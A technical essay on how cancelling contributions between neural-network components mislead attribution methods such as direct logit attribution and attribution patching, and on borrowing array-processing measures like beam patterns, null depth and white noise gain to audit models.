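Copy suppression changes the prediction. In the four-layer model from *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, later heads seem instead to clean up after an earlier one. The study tracks this with a projection ratio,

(a · b) / ‖b‖²

which measures how much of vector b is present in vector a. Here b is the output of one head in the first layer, L0H2, and a is the running vector. The ratio is close to 1 after L0H2 writes and stays there through the second layer. The attention heads of the third layer then reduce it to 0.12. When the experimenters removed L0H2's output from what the six opposing heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91.

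Direct logit attribution lists the writing and the erasing as separate contributions. The study compared the model's two most likely next tokens at every position of 30 text samples. L0H2's contribution to the difference between their logits correlated at −0.70 with the contribution from the erasing. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of what L0H2 appeared to add.

The study then looked for prompts on which the scores would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model assigns a higher probability to "bottom" than to "top", and L0H2 gets a substantial positive score. That score hardly changes when L0H2's input is replaced with random, unrelated text, so it does not show that L0H2 used the sentence to help work out the answer. The same replacement greatly changes the scores of other heads that direct logit attribution ranks highly.

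This swap shows that L0H2 does not use the prompt, but it does not show erasure, because a head that always added the same amount and was never opposed would give the same result. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios. Together, the two results suggest that L0H2 pushes towards certain tokens whatever the prompt, and that later heads remove most of the push. The study, which covers one head in one small model, recommends averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious contributions cancel out, and checking the scores with activation patching.

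Among the larger models Oskin measured, the main one has the GPT-2 Small architecture. It can evidently produce its predicted token without nearly all of the opposing contributions, provided that the positive contributions they offset are removed too. Eight components were enough to produce the token after Oskin set every other neuron and attention channel at that position to zero. Eight random components did not produce it for any of 115 predictions.

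Oskin regards the opposing part as housekeeping. About three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it received, regardless of what the model is about to predict. This fits erasure well but copy suppression less well, because the test checks only whether the top token stays the same, not whether its probability does. A head that corrects overconfidence could matter a good deal without changing the top token.

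Signals cancel even more between components than at the output. About a dozen earlier components account for 90 per cent of the net input to a neuron, but it takes many thousands to account for 90 per cent of the sum of the absolute values of all inputs.

### Removing a head can relax its opponent

Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a logit and a suppression head, in response, subtracts 2. Removing the copying head also removes the suppression, so the logit falls by only 1. The copying head has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1. In general, if later components cancel a fraction r of what a component writes, its direct effect is 1/(1 − r) times its total effect.

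Following McGrath and co-authors (2023), McDougall and colleagues use the term self-repair for later components compensating when something disturbs an earlier one. They measured it on a task in which a sentence mentions John and Mary, Mary then gives something to someone, and the model has to continue with "John". They removed the three heads in GPT-2 Small that do most of the copying of the right name to the output, and recorded how much every later head's contribution changed. They calculated each head's share of the repair by dividing its change by the total change. Two suppression heads accounted for 39 per cent of the repair, almost entirely because they had less to suppress.

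Other heads, called backup heads, began to promote the right name once the copying heads were ablated, but did not oppose them in the ordinary run. An ablation experiment alone cannot distinguish this mechanism from suppression, because in both cases the output falls by less than direct logit attribution predicts. Contributions cancel in the ordinary run only with suppression, so a large direct effect combined with a small total effect does not prove cancellation.

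### How a near-balance fools attribution patching

Activation patching captures total effects, including self-repair, but it needs a separate run for each component. A prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that estimates all of the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

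estimate = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient of the output

This is gradient times input applied to the model's internal activations, with the other run as the baseline. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, and recommends using the method to find candidates to check with slower experiments. False positives do little harm because those experiments expose them, but a component wrongly estimated to have almost no effect goes unchecked.

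Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two ways this happens. One is saturation. If an attention head already gives nearly all of its weight to one token, small changes barely affect that weight, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the activation completely might still change the weight a lot. This is the flat-slope problem that Integrated Gradients was designed to solve, and it can occur without cancellation.

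Attribution patching can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total effect of 1. Attribution patching estimates the direct effect accurately because the direct path is nearly linear. But the indirect path runs through attention and MLP layers, and the estimate for it is 10 per cent too strong, at −9.9. The estimated total is then 0.1, a tenth of the true value, and the component drops far down the ranking.

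Attribution patching would be exact in a fully linear network, however much the effects cancelled, so its error always comes from a non-linearity. Cancellation determines how large the error is relative to the total effect. An error of 0.9 would be minor for a component with a total effect of −9, but it is 90% of the total for a component with a total effect of 1. The cancellation ratio measures this sensitivity. Here its two terms are the direct and indirect effects, and the ratio is 19.

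### AtP\* and GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues address each problem with a method called AtP\*. For saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly after replacing a query or key, the two vectors that determine where a head attends, and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

For cancellation they use GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once per layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every indirect path through that layer. With L layers, the score is

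(1/(L − 1)) × Σₗ |estimate with layer l dropped|

Dividing by L − 1 makes up for the repetition that drops the component's own layer, where the estimate is always zero.

In the example above, suppose the network has eleven layers, the component is in the first, and its whole indirect effect runs through the fifth. Dropping the fifth layer leaves only the direct effect, 10. Dropping the first gives 0, and dropping any of the other nine gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 1.09, against a true effect of 1. The two are close only by chance, since the score would be 0.60 with 21 layers. GradDrop keeps the component high enough in the ranking for someone to check it but does not measure the effect accurately.

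The evidence that cancellation caused real misses comes from testing Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, on a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that plain attribution patching ranked much too low and GradDrop recovered. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

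If the direct and total effects had the same sign, later components cancelled 81 per cent of the first neuron's direct effect and 92 per cent of the second's. Overestimating the indirect effect by 23 per cent for the first neuron, or 9 per cent for the second, would have reduced the estimated total effect to zero.

The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why the method missed it. Two indirect paths may have cancelled each other, which GradDrop can also reveal, but the ratio does not test this. The evidence for cancellation between direct and indirect effects is therefore a clearly correct calculation and two neurons that fit it.

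GradDrop requires a backward run for every layer, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused. Most of the improvement for attention heads on the same pair of prompts came from the remedy for saturation, not from GradDrop. GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompts. A component's effects that nearly cancel on one pair usually don't on the next, so a component that scores near zero on one pair gets a reasonable score on others. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method for single pairs and plain attribution patching for neurons averaged over many pairs.

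Averaging over prompts can introduce another kind of cancellation, in which positive effects on some prompts offset negative effects on others. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens frequently, and they take absolute values before averaging the estimates. They measure it with a "cancellation ratio" that runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.9 on their scale corresponds to a ratio of 10 as defined here.

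They also propose estimating what the method still misses by patching random subsets of the low-ranked components and using the results to calculate an upper limit on the largest remaining effect. The calculation assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up. Self-repair violates that assumption, although using small subsets (1 or 3 per cent of components) limits the resulting error.

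### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly addressed the non-linearities themselves. Relevance patching (Jafari et al., 2025) replaces the gradients with propagation coefficients in the style of layer-wise relevance propagation. Edin et al. (2025) change how gradients pass through normalization and the softmax, the function that makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Weight that one token loses moves to other tokens, which biases gradient-based scores. Neither method specifically targets a balance between direct and indirect effects.

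Layer normalization seemed a likely source of attribution patching's errors. It divides the running vector by its spread, so every component affects the scale of all the others. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed scale instead. They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary type in GPT-2 Small. The errors were no smaller without normalization. But the researchers patched the entire running vector, where Nanda had already found attribution patching to be inaccurate, so normalization might still matter for single heads or neurons.

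Removing normalization did eliminate an error in direct logit attribution. In the original model, the method's scores for attention heads differed from the true direct effects by 49 per cent on average, because it treats the final rescaling as fixed. Without normalization, the difference was zero. But erasure would make the scores just as misleading in such a model, because an exact direct effect still counts what L0H2 writes separately from what later heads remove.

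Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation. If δ is the change in the activation and H the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, then

true effect ≈ estimate + ½ δᵀHδ

Computing the new term takes one extra backward run per component and does not require all of H. The term depends on the curvature of the whole network after the component. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the activation function's local curvature for the correction produced errors of more than 750 per cent. Zhang and Wang describe AtP\* as a local correction of this kind. That description may fit the AtP\* remedy for saturation but does not fit GradDrop, which changes the gradients through later layers.

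The formula can overshoot for large changes, so they also divide the change into several steps and correct each one. The next table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error for Integrated Gradients applied to a component, with the gradient averaged over ten points.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Average over ten points |
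|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too slow |

The correction works very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The poor results are puzzling because completeness guarantees that averaging the gradient over enough points gives the exact effect of the patch. On the Pythia task, the error was 17.3 per cent with ten points and about 18.5 per cent with 35, so adding points did not reduce it. Some of the remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the change the experimenters patched and the one they differentiated.

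On the same metric, Edin and co-authors' method did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang point out that it was built for a different purpose, scoring the connections between components. They did not test AtP\* or relevance patching, so their results do not show which correction is best.

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. In the example with effects of 10 and −9, the term is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.1, so the score is 9. If the component had only the indirect effect, the same term would be divided by 9.9 and the score would be 0.09. A high score can therefore result from cancelling effects or from strong curvature in the network, and the cause can't be determined from the score alone. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of components. The flagged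 components included 89 per cent of those with errors above half their true effect, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

One component the score flags is a head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names. Its true effect is 4.4 times the estimate, and it ranks seventh by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moves it up to twelfth. The error probably comes from curvature or from indirect paths that oppose one another, rather than from the cancellation between direct and indirect effects that GradDrop was built to address. As Nanda describes the task, such heads operate at the repeated name, and other heads then carry the information to the end of the sentence. A head that acts only at the repeated name has no direct effect on the prediction for its indirect effect to cancel.

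The most recent correction makes no assumption about the cause of the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) run activation patching on a sample of components to measure the error in each estimate. Many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so they add the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. They then use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using all the measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

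This version offers little protection against cancellation. Adding the same number to every estimate doesn't change their order, so a component whose estimate is wrongly low is still ranked too low. Its small estimate also makes it unlikely to be measured exactly, unless the sample happens to include it.

A second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts of the same task. It could recover a component that the estimate misses in the same way every time. On a fact-completion task, it cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent without exact measurements on the prompts under study. According to Zhang and colleagues, the correction saves as much computation as its initial measurements required within a few thousand prompts.

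Accidental balances change from prompt to prompt, which is why GradDrop loses much of its benefit under averaging. The errors on the fact task mostly kept their sign and remained after averaging, so accidental balances are unlikely to be their main source. A steady bias from saturation or curvature is more plausible, although a later component that opposes an earlier one on every prompt could produce the same pattern.

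### When attribution and patching rank components differently

The two kinds of score disagreed almost completely in a study of two reward models. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number for the answer's quality, which developers use to train language models on human preferences. That number is a weighted sum of the entries of the final vector, so one can attribute it to components in the same way as a logit. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, computed these attributions for two 32-layer reward models, then patched all 64 attention and MLP blocks in each by swapping their outputs between a preferred and a rejected answer.

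Attribution did not predict the effects of patching. The average rank correlation between attribution scores and patching effects was −0.26 for one model, Skywork, and −0.03 for the other, ArmoRM, whereas good predictions would give a correlation near 1. For a pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, Skywork's largest attribution scores belonged to its last three MLPs (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), which had almost no effect when patched. The largest patching effects belonged to the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09).

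Nadaf blames redundancy, arguing that parallel paths can make up for a late MLP while nothing can replace the early layers. That would be self-repair, and some of it might involve cancellation. But this explanation cannot apply to the last MLP, which has the highest attribution score, because no later component can compensate for it. Apart from the final rescaling, swapping its output should change the reward by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. If 5.60 is its contribution to one answer, it may contribute about as much to the other, so the swap would change little. If 5.60 is already the difference, the swap should have changed the reward by about that much, and the rescaling or the way the experiment lined up two different texts would have to explain why it didn't.

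The large effects at the other end can also be explained without cancellation. Attribution counts only what a component writes at the last token, but the patch replaces its output at every token. Swapping the first MLP's output therefore gives all later layers information about the wrong answer's words. This would change the reward a great deal in almost any model, even though the first MLP writes little to the output directly. Since early layers act mostly through later ones, while late layers mostly affect the output directly, the two measures can easily give opposite rankings.

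The two measures therefore capture different things, which is enough to explain most of the disagreement. The data are also limited, as Nadaf acknowledges, with one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model. Three of the six correlations were statistically significant, and all three were negative.

A fairer test for cancellation would patch only the last token, once with all later components held fixed and once with them free to change. Both measurements would use the same two answers and the same position, so any gap between them would come from changes in the later components. Comparing those components' ordinary contributions before and after the patch would show whether they had been opposing the patched component or had served only as backups.

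## Array-processing measures as tools for auditing decisions

Array engineers check a finished array by feeding test signals into it and measuring the output. An auditor with some test patterns and a sample of data can check a trained network in much the same way.

No published study appears to have used beam patterns, null depth or white noise gain to check attribution scores. In the closest work, Liu and colleagues compare the positive and negative contributions of paths through a network, and speech engineers plot beam patterns for networks that process microphone signals. The case for using these measures in audits is therefore mostly inferred from array theory, using the two-sensor model. The speech networks offer a partial test of that inference.

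### Sweeping the response

A beam pattern needs a set of possible sources. For a network, a source is any pattern v that could appear on top of an input x, and the response to it is

response(v) = [F(x + hv) − F(x)] / h

where h is the size of the change. For a very small h, this is the gradient multiplied by v. Squaring the response for every v in the set gives the beam pattern.

The two-sensor model with weights (1, −1) outputs 1 for the signal pattern (1, 0), 0 for the shared distractor (1, 1) and −1 for a fault in sensor 2 alone, (0, 1). An auditor who has only the attribution scores, 101 and −100, must work out these responses, which is easy for a linear model with two inputs but very hard for a deep network with thousands.

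Speech networks make a good test because sound arrives from physical directions that researchers know. Many of these networks are neural beamformers, which compute microphone weights from the recording. *Explainable DNN-based Beamformer with Postfilter* (Cohen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how to plot the pattern. The researchers run the network on a recording, hold the resulting weights fixed, and apply them to a simulated noise source at successive positions on a semicircle around the microphones.

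Such plots can show that filters behave differently from what their designers expected. He, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Attention for Far-Field Speech Recognition with Deep Beamforming Neural Networks*, trained a speech recogniser with four microphones and ten learned filters, and expected each filter to favour one direction. Instead, each filter amplified sound from many directions, and its strongest and weakest directions differed by only about 3 decibels, a factor of two in power. They suggest that ten filters were too few to give every direction its own filter. Each training recording also had only one noise source, so a filter could succeed by being weak in the direction of that noise, whatever it did elsewhere.

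Even so, a module that weighted the ten filters by their usefulness cut the recogniser's word error rate from 15.6 to 13.0 per cent. Later layers use several filters at once, so the whole recogniser may be more selective than any single filter. Sweeping the filters one by one can't detect this added selectivity.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the speaker and a noise source were 20 degrees apart. The network aimed a narrow beam at the speaker but formed no null towards the noise, while a conventional minimum variance beamformer did form one. The network still formed no null when they added a penalty for noise that got through the beamformer, or when they separately tried training with the speaker and noise at fixed angles.

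Yet the complete system improved their noise reduction measure by 54 decibels, against 41 for the conventional beamformer with its own post-filter. (The conventional system did better on speech quality.) The network's second stage filters a single channel, so it cannot use direction, but a version with only that stage also reached 41 decibels. Someone who saw only the noise reduction could have credited it to spatial cancellation that wasn't there. *Insights Into Deep Non-linear Filters for Improved Multi-channel Speech Enhancement* (Tesch and Gerkmann, 2022) gives the same warning about performance scores in general, since a network can also improve by making better use of timing and frequency.

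In *Linearly Constrained Deep Beamformer for Multi-Speaker Scenarios*, Zaidel, Engel and colleagues (2026), from the same university as Cohen, got nulls from a similar network. They penalised leaked interference on a logarithmic scale. Under an ordinary squared penalty, reducing the leaked power from 1 to 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.9, but reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the penalty by only 0.009. On a decibel scale, both steps lower it by 10, so training keeps deepening the null. The researchers also gave the network estimates of how each speaker's voice reached the microphones, so the result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

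They also compared networks with and without these estimates. With three speakers in simulated rooms without echoes, the guided network weakened the two interfering voices by 10.2 and 8.5 decibels, and the unguided one by 10.7 and 9.0. Despite the similar scores, the guided network had the more coherent beam pattern. In a further test, all three people talked throughout, so no part of the recording contained the wanted speaker alone. The unguided network then weakened the interfering voices by less than 0.05 decibels, while a network with exact spatial information still managed about 10. The unguided network's less coherent beam pattern was at most a hint that it depended on hearing the wanted speaker alone, which became clear only when the test conditions changed.

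### Null depth and white noise gain

Null depth puts a number on one dip in the pattern. With g as the gradient of the output, a as the wanted pattern and v as the unwanted one, it is

20 log₁₀(|g·a| / |g·v|) decibels

Attribution scores barely change with the depth of a null. If sensor 2 has a weight of −0.99 and a reading of 100, its score is −99 and the null is 40 decibels deep. Changing the weight to −0.999 moves the score to −99.9, a change of less than 1 per cent, but it deepens the null to 60 decibels and cuts the interference power that leaks through 100-fold.

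Networks can form deep nulls. *Binaural Angular Separation Network* (2024) describes a test of a two-microphone network that needs no access to the network's weights. The experimenters played interfering sound from each of eight loudspeakers in turn and measured how much energy remained. The network reduced sound from 90 and 270 degrees by more than 40 decibels. They suspected that it was keeping sounds that reach both microphones at almost the same time. If so, artificially delaying one input should rotate the pattern, and it did. This is stronger evidence than a plot alone because the prediction could have failed.

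In *Neural Directional Filtering Using a Compact Microphone Array* (2025), by contrast, a network trained to copy a chosen pattern reached only 25 decibels of attenuation in the direction of the null. Its response also became more variable where the chosen pattern had more than 15 decibels of attenuation, so a single measurement of a deep null may not be representative.

A deep null can be very narrow. The weights (1, −0.990) suppress a distractor along (1, 1) by 40 decibels, but suppress one along (1, 1.2) by only 14.5 decibels. An auditor should therefore report the weakest suppression across all plausible distractors.

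Testing one disturbance at a time can also mislead. A linear filter using D sensors can null at most D − 1 interfering sources while keeping the wanted one. Tesch and Gerkmann (2021), in *Nonlinear Spatial Filtering in Multichannel Speech Enhancement*, show that a non-linear filter can suppress more than D − 1 without adapting to the sources' positions. The linear limit therefore doesn't apply to networks, and a network's response to two sources need not equal the sum of its responses to each, so the combinations that matter need to be tested directly.

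White noise gain, (g·a)² / ‖g‖², covers input changes that nobody thought to include in the sweep. Its square root is the length of the smallest input change that moves the output as much as one unit of signal, as long as the model is close to linear. An attribution score for one input does not provide this length. For the steering vector (1, 0.9) and weights (10, −10), the gain is 0.005 and its square root is 0.071. Adding 0.05 to sensor 1 and subtracting 0.05 from sensor 2 raises the output by 1. With the original weights (1, −1), raising the output by 1 this way takes a change of 0.5 at each sensor.

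The same length, ‖g‖, also limits how much error in the wanted pattern the weights can tolerate. Elbir and colleagues describe array designs that guarantee a full response to every steering vector within a distance ε of the assumed one. For fixed weights, the lowest response within that distance is |g·a| − ε‖g‖, which reaches zero when ε equals the square root of the white noise gain. In the example, the weights (10, −10) cancel the signal completely if it actually arrives along (0.95, 0.95).

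The evidence for this measure comes from arrays. *Neural Directional Filtering* (2024) includes a fixed beamformer whose designers let the white noise gain fall to −15 decibels, or 0.03, to get a sharper pattern. White noise was then the main limit on its performance. It is not known whether a low gain predicts failures as reliably in classifiers or language models.

The measure also depends on units. If someone divides sensor 2's reading by ten before it enters the model, its weight must become −10 to give the same output. The white noise gain then drops from 0.5 to 0.0099, although the model behaves as before. The formula assumes that errors are equally large in every input, so the uncorrected number is close to meaningless for a table with income in dollars and age in years. An auditor who knows the actual errors should replace ‖g‖² with gᵀNg, where N is their covariance matrix.

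### The cancellation ratio

An auditor can compute the cancellation ratio from any list of contributions, but people who look only at the tallest bars in a chart will miss it.

The ratio can help decide which parts to score. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) examines methods that divide responsibility for a prediction among the training examples instead of the inputs. Positive and negative influences often cancel, which gives most training examples large scores and makes the important ones hard to pick out. The cancellation is worst for parameters that most examples use, such as a bias term, which can have a large total gradient even if the model could do without it. Leaving out such parameters should make the scores more informative.

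The choice of parts also matters inside networks. In Liu and colleagues' digit classifier, one neuron's effects through the neurons of the next layer mostly had the same sign. When they split those effects into complete paths, the positive and negative totals grew while the net stayed the same. In their method, the paths through a component always add up exactly to its contribution, so ratios for neurons, layers and paths have the same denominator and differ only in how finely they divide the network. Their search algorithm can list the strongest paths in a network with about 10²⁸ paths. Calculating the exact ratio requires all the paths, but the strongest ones can reveal a large opposing pair.

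A high ratio means that small errors in the contributions can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the output. With contributions of 101 and −100, errors of 1 per cent in opposite directions move the output by 2.01. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 per cent in each contribution give the output a standard deviation of 1.42, and if both sensors drift upwards by 1 per cent, the output moves by only 0.01. Many real faults, such as a change in lighting or supply voltage, affect inputs together. Whether a ratio of 201 is dangerous therefore depends on how the errors are correlated, which the ratio doesn't measure.

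### Patterns from a decoder of brain signals

The covariance-corrected pattern, or activation pattern, is the measure most used inside networks, mainly in neuroscience. The most detailed recent example is *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues, 2026), which used existing data from 27 people who listened to stories while 208 sensors around the head measured the brain's magnetic field. The paper's network takes three seconds of these recordings and selects the matching audio from 1,005 candidates. It was correct 39.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

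The first layers are linear so that someone can interpret them. They split the recording into 25 branches. Branch k combines the sensors with weights wₖ and then passes the result through a filter hₖ that spans 150 milliseconds and favours certain frequencies. A non-linear network processes the 25 outputs. The pattern for a branch is

gₖ ∝ Rₕwₖ

where Rₕ is the covariance matrix of the recordings after filter hₖ has acted on every sensor. The weights only have to cancel interference that this filter lets through, so a covariance matrix that includes other frequencies would give the wrong answer.

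The two-sensor model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the usual signal, distractor and noise pass the filter, so the weights are (1, −0.990) and the pattern is proportional to (2.99, 0). Suppose also that sensor 2 picks up a hum with a power of 100 that the filter removes. Using the unfiltered covariance matrix then gives (2.99, −99), which assigns almost all of the signal to sensor 2, although that sensor contains none of it.

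Semenkov and colleagues converted the patterns into likely locations in the brain. The main locations were in the auditory areas on both sides, with others in the frontal and medial temporal lobes. This agrees with earlier studies of speech perception, although nobody knows the true sources in these recordings. The researchers had removed signals from the eyes and heart before training, because both can follow the rhythm of a story and give the network a shortcut.

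Patterns cannot show which properties of speech the decoder uses, so this was tested separately. Stretches of a recording that coincided with some feature, such as a vowel, were replaced with stretches from the same person in which the feature was absent. As a control, they were replaced with other stretches in which it was present. Any replacement does some damage, so the feature's effect is the difference between the two results. For 15 of 19 features, removing the feature lowered the correct audio's rank more than the control did. The average difference was 76 places for silence, 61 for loudness and 39 for vowels. These differences cannot be used to rank the features by importance, because replacing a long silence changes more of the recording than replacing a short consonant. All 15 effects reappeared in six separately trained models.

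The combination is a good model for an audit, since the patterns estimate where the signal is and the replacements test what the decision depends on. But a pattern describes only one branch, and the later layers could subtract one branch from another. If the sources behind several branches are correlated, each pattern is also a mixture of the sources' true patterns. This is because, for optimal weights, the covariance matrix times the weights equals the true patterns times the covariance matrix of the sources.

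The way the covariance matrix is estimated can also distort the pattern. Semenkov and colleagues use shrinkage, a standard way to reduce sampling error by pulling the estimate slightly towards a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying this estimate by the weights puts some of the raw weights back into the pattern. In the two-sensor model, shrinkage of just 1 per cent changes the result from (2.99, 0) to (3.98, −1.00), which gives the noise sensor an entry a quarter as large as the signal sensor's. The effect is large here because the distractor is strong, and it may be small in the brain recordings. Computing the pattern for those recordings with several amounts of shrinkage would show whether it matters there.

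### Loading a model to make it easier to explain

Diagonal loading changes the model being audited. For a linear read-out, an auditor can refit the weights with an increasing penalty on their length and track the scores and accuracy. If large opposing scores shrink while accuracy holds, the cancellation was unnecessary, as can happen with nearly identical inputs. If accuracy collapses, it depended on the cancellation. Scores from a single fitted model cannot distinguish these cases.

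The original two-sensor example belongs to the second kind. With signal power 1, interference power 100 and noise power 1, the weight on sensor 1 stays at 1 and the other quantities change as follows. The fifth column gives the ratio for readings of 101 and 100.

| Loading | Weight on sensor 2 | Null depth | White noise gain | Cancellation ratio | Signal to interference plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
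| 0 | −0.990 | 40 dB | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.901 | 20 dB | 0.55 | 18 | 0.36 |
| 100 | −0.498 | 6 dB | 0.80 | 2.9 | 0.04 |

A loading of 100 halves the noise-cancelling weight, so the model removes much less of the distractor. The output for these readings is now 51, of which the signal accounts for 1 and the distractor for 50, and the ratio of signal to interference plus noise has fallen about 13-fold. The same change also makes the model look much easier to explain by the usual signs, because the opposing scores no longer nearly cancel and the white noise gain has improved.

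A developer who penalises cancellation during training to get tidy explanations could make the same trade without noticing. Detecting it requires test data with disturbances as strong as those in actual use, because accuracy on data with a weak distractor would not reveal it.

### An answer that comes from interference

Sometimes the cancellation is the computation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. They found that the logit for a candidate answer c to the sum a + b is approximately

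Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with only five values of the frequency k. This formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. At the right answer a + b − c is zero, so all the waves peak together. At wrong answers they are out of step and largely cancel.

A smaller case is easy to check. For modulus 7 with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 and equal amplitudes, the contributions are:

| Steps from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Logit |
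|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The last column is a kind of beam pattern over candidate answers, with a peak at the right one. Attributing the winning logit gives each frequency a score of 1 and a cancellation ratio of 1. The cancellation happens only in the logits of the wrong answers, so an auditor who explains only the chosen answer misses it.

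Without frequency 3, the right answer scores 2 and its highest-scoring rival scores 0.40. The lead shrinks from 3.5 to 1.6 but the answer stays the same, and by symmetry the same is true when either of the other two frequencies is removed. Even one frequency alone picks the right answer, with a lead of 0.38. No single frequency decides the outcome, because the other two still agree only at the right answer. Each frequency adds to the margin against error, by an amount that depends on the rival. Frequency 3 supplies 1.90 of the lead over an answer one step away but only 0.38 of the lead over an answer two steps away.

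An ablation test can therefore find a frequency important or unimportant depending on whether researchers measure answers or loss. Removing frequency 3 changes no answers, but it raises the standard training loss, which also depends on the margins, from 0.17 to 0.53. In the trained network, Nanda and colleagues found that the loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five.

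This network also shows that loading does not always have a drawback. Nanda and colleagues found that it learned the general method only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. It memorised the examples early in training, and weight decay later removed the memorised part. Weight decay therefore made the network both more accurate on new sums and easier to explain.

### Objections

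The most basic objection is that a network does not come with a set of directions to sweep. For addition modulo 113, the task supplies them, but even a closely related task needs different ones. Earlier researchers had found that networks for modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was an artefact of using wave patterns that suit addition. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition when each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. In patterns based on these exponents, the same kind of network looks simple. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already pointed out that ordinary Fourier patterns are specific to addition, and looked for a method that would also work for other operations of this kind.

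No such theory exists for a hiring model or an image classifier, so the auditor has to propose the patterns. Reasonable candidates are changes that should not matter, such as a different camera, a watermark or another accent. A sweep over them can find a dependence that is hard to see in scores on individual inputs, but it cannot rule out dependence on a pattern nobody proposed.

An apparent null is evidence of learned cancellation only if the response is clearly weaker than the responses to random patterns that affect the same inputs by similar amounts. In a model with n inputs, the average squared response to a random pattern of fixed length is 1/n of the largest possible. With 1,000 inputs, the response to a typical random pattern is therefore about 30 decibels below the peak, even if the model has not learned to reject anything.

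Examining a network's internal activations can support the choice of directions. In *Localizing Spatial Information in Neural Spatiospectral Filters*, Briegleb, Haubner and colleagues (2023) grouped the activations of a speech network by similarity. After a layer with memory, 95 per cent of the moments from a given speaker position fell into the same group, compared with 78 per cent before it. When two speakers stood at the same position, the figure after that layer was only 66 per cent, where 50 per cent means no distinction. The layer therefore represents mainly where the sound comes from rather than who is speaking, so direction is a sensible variable to sweep.

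A second objection is that the local linear model changes with the input. In *Enhanced Neural Beamformer with Spatial Information for Target Speech Extraction*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) plotted the beam patterns of three neural beamformers during four parts of one recording, with the wanted speaker at 79 degrees and an interfering speaker at 164. While both talked, all three networks suppressed sound from the interfering speaker's direction. While neither talked, all three strongly suppressed sound from near 90 degrees, close to the wanted speaker, and the researchers could not explain why. An auditor who had plotted only the silent part would have concluded that the networks suppress the speaker they are meant to extract.

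Small steps can also miss effects that larger steps reveal. The toy heart-attack detector ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) has a gradient of zero when both symptoms are present, so a sweep with tiny changes finds a null in every direction. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.2 is enough to produce an output of 0.08. Sweeps therefore need realistic step sizes and many starting inputs, and the auditor should report the spread of the results as well as the average. This takes much more computation than producing one set of scores.

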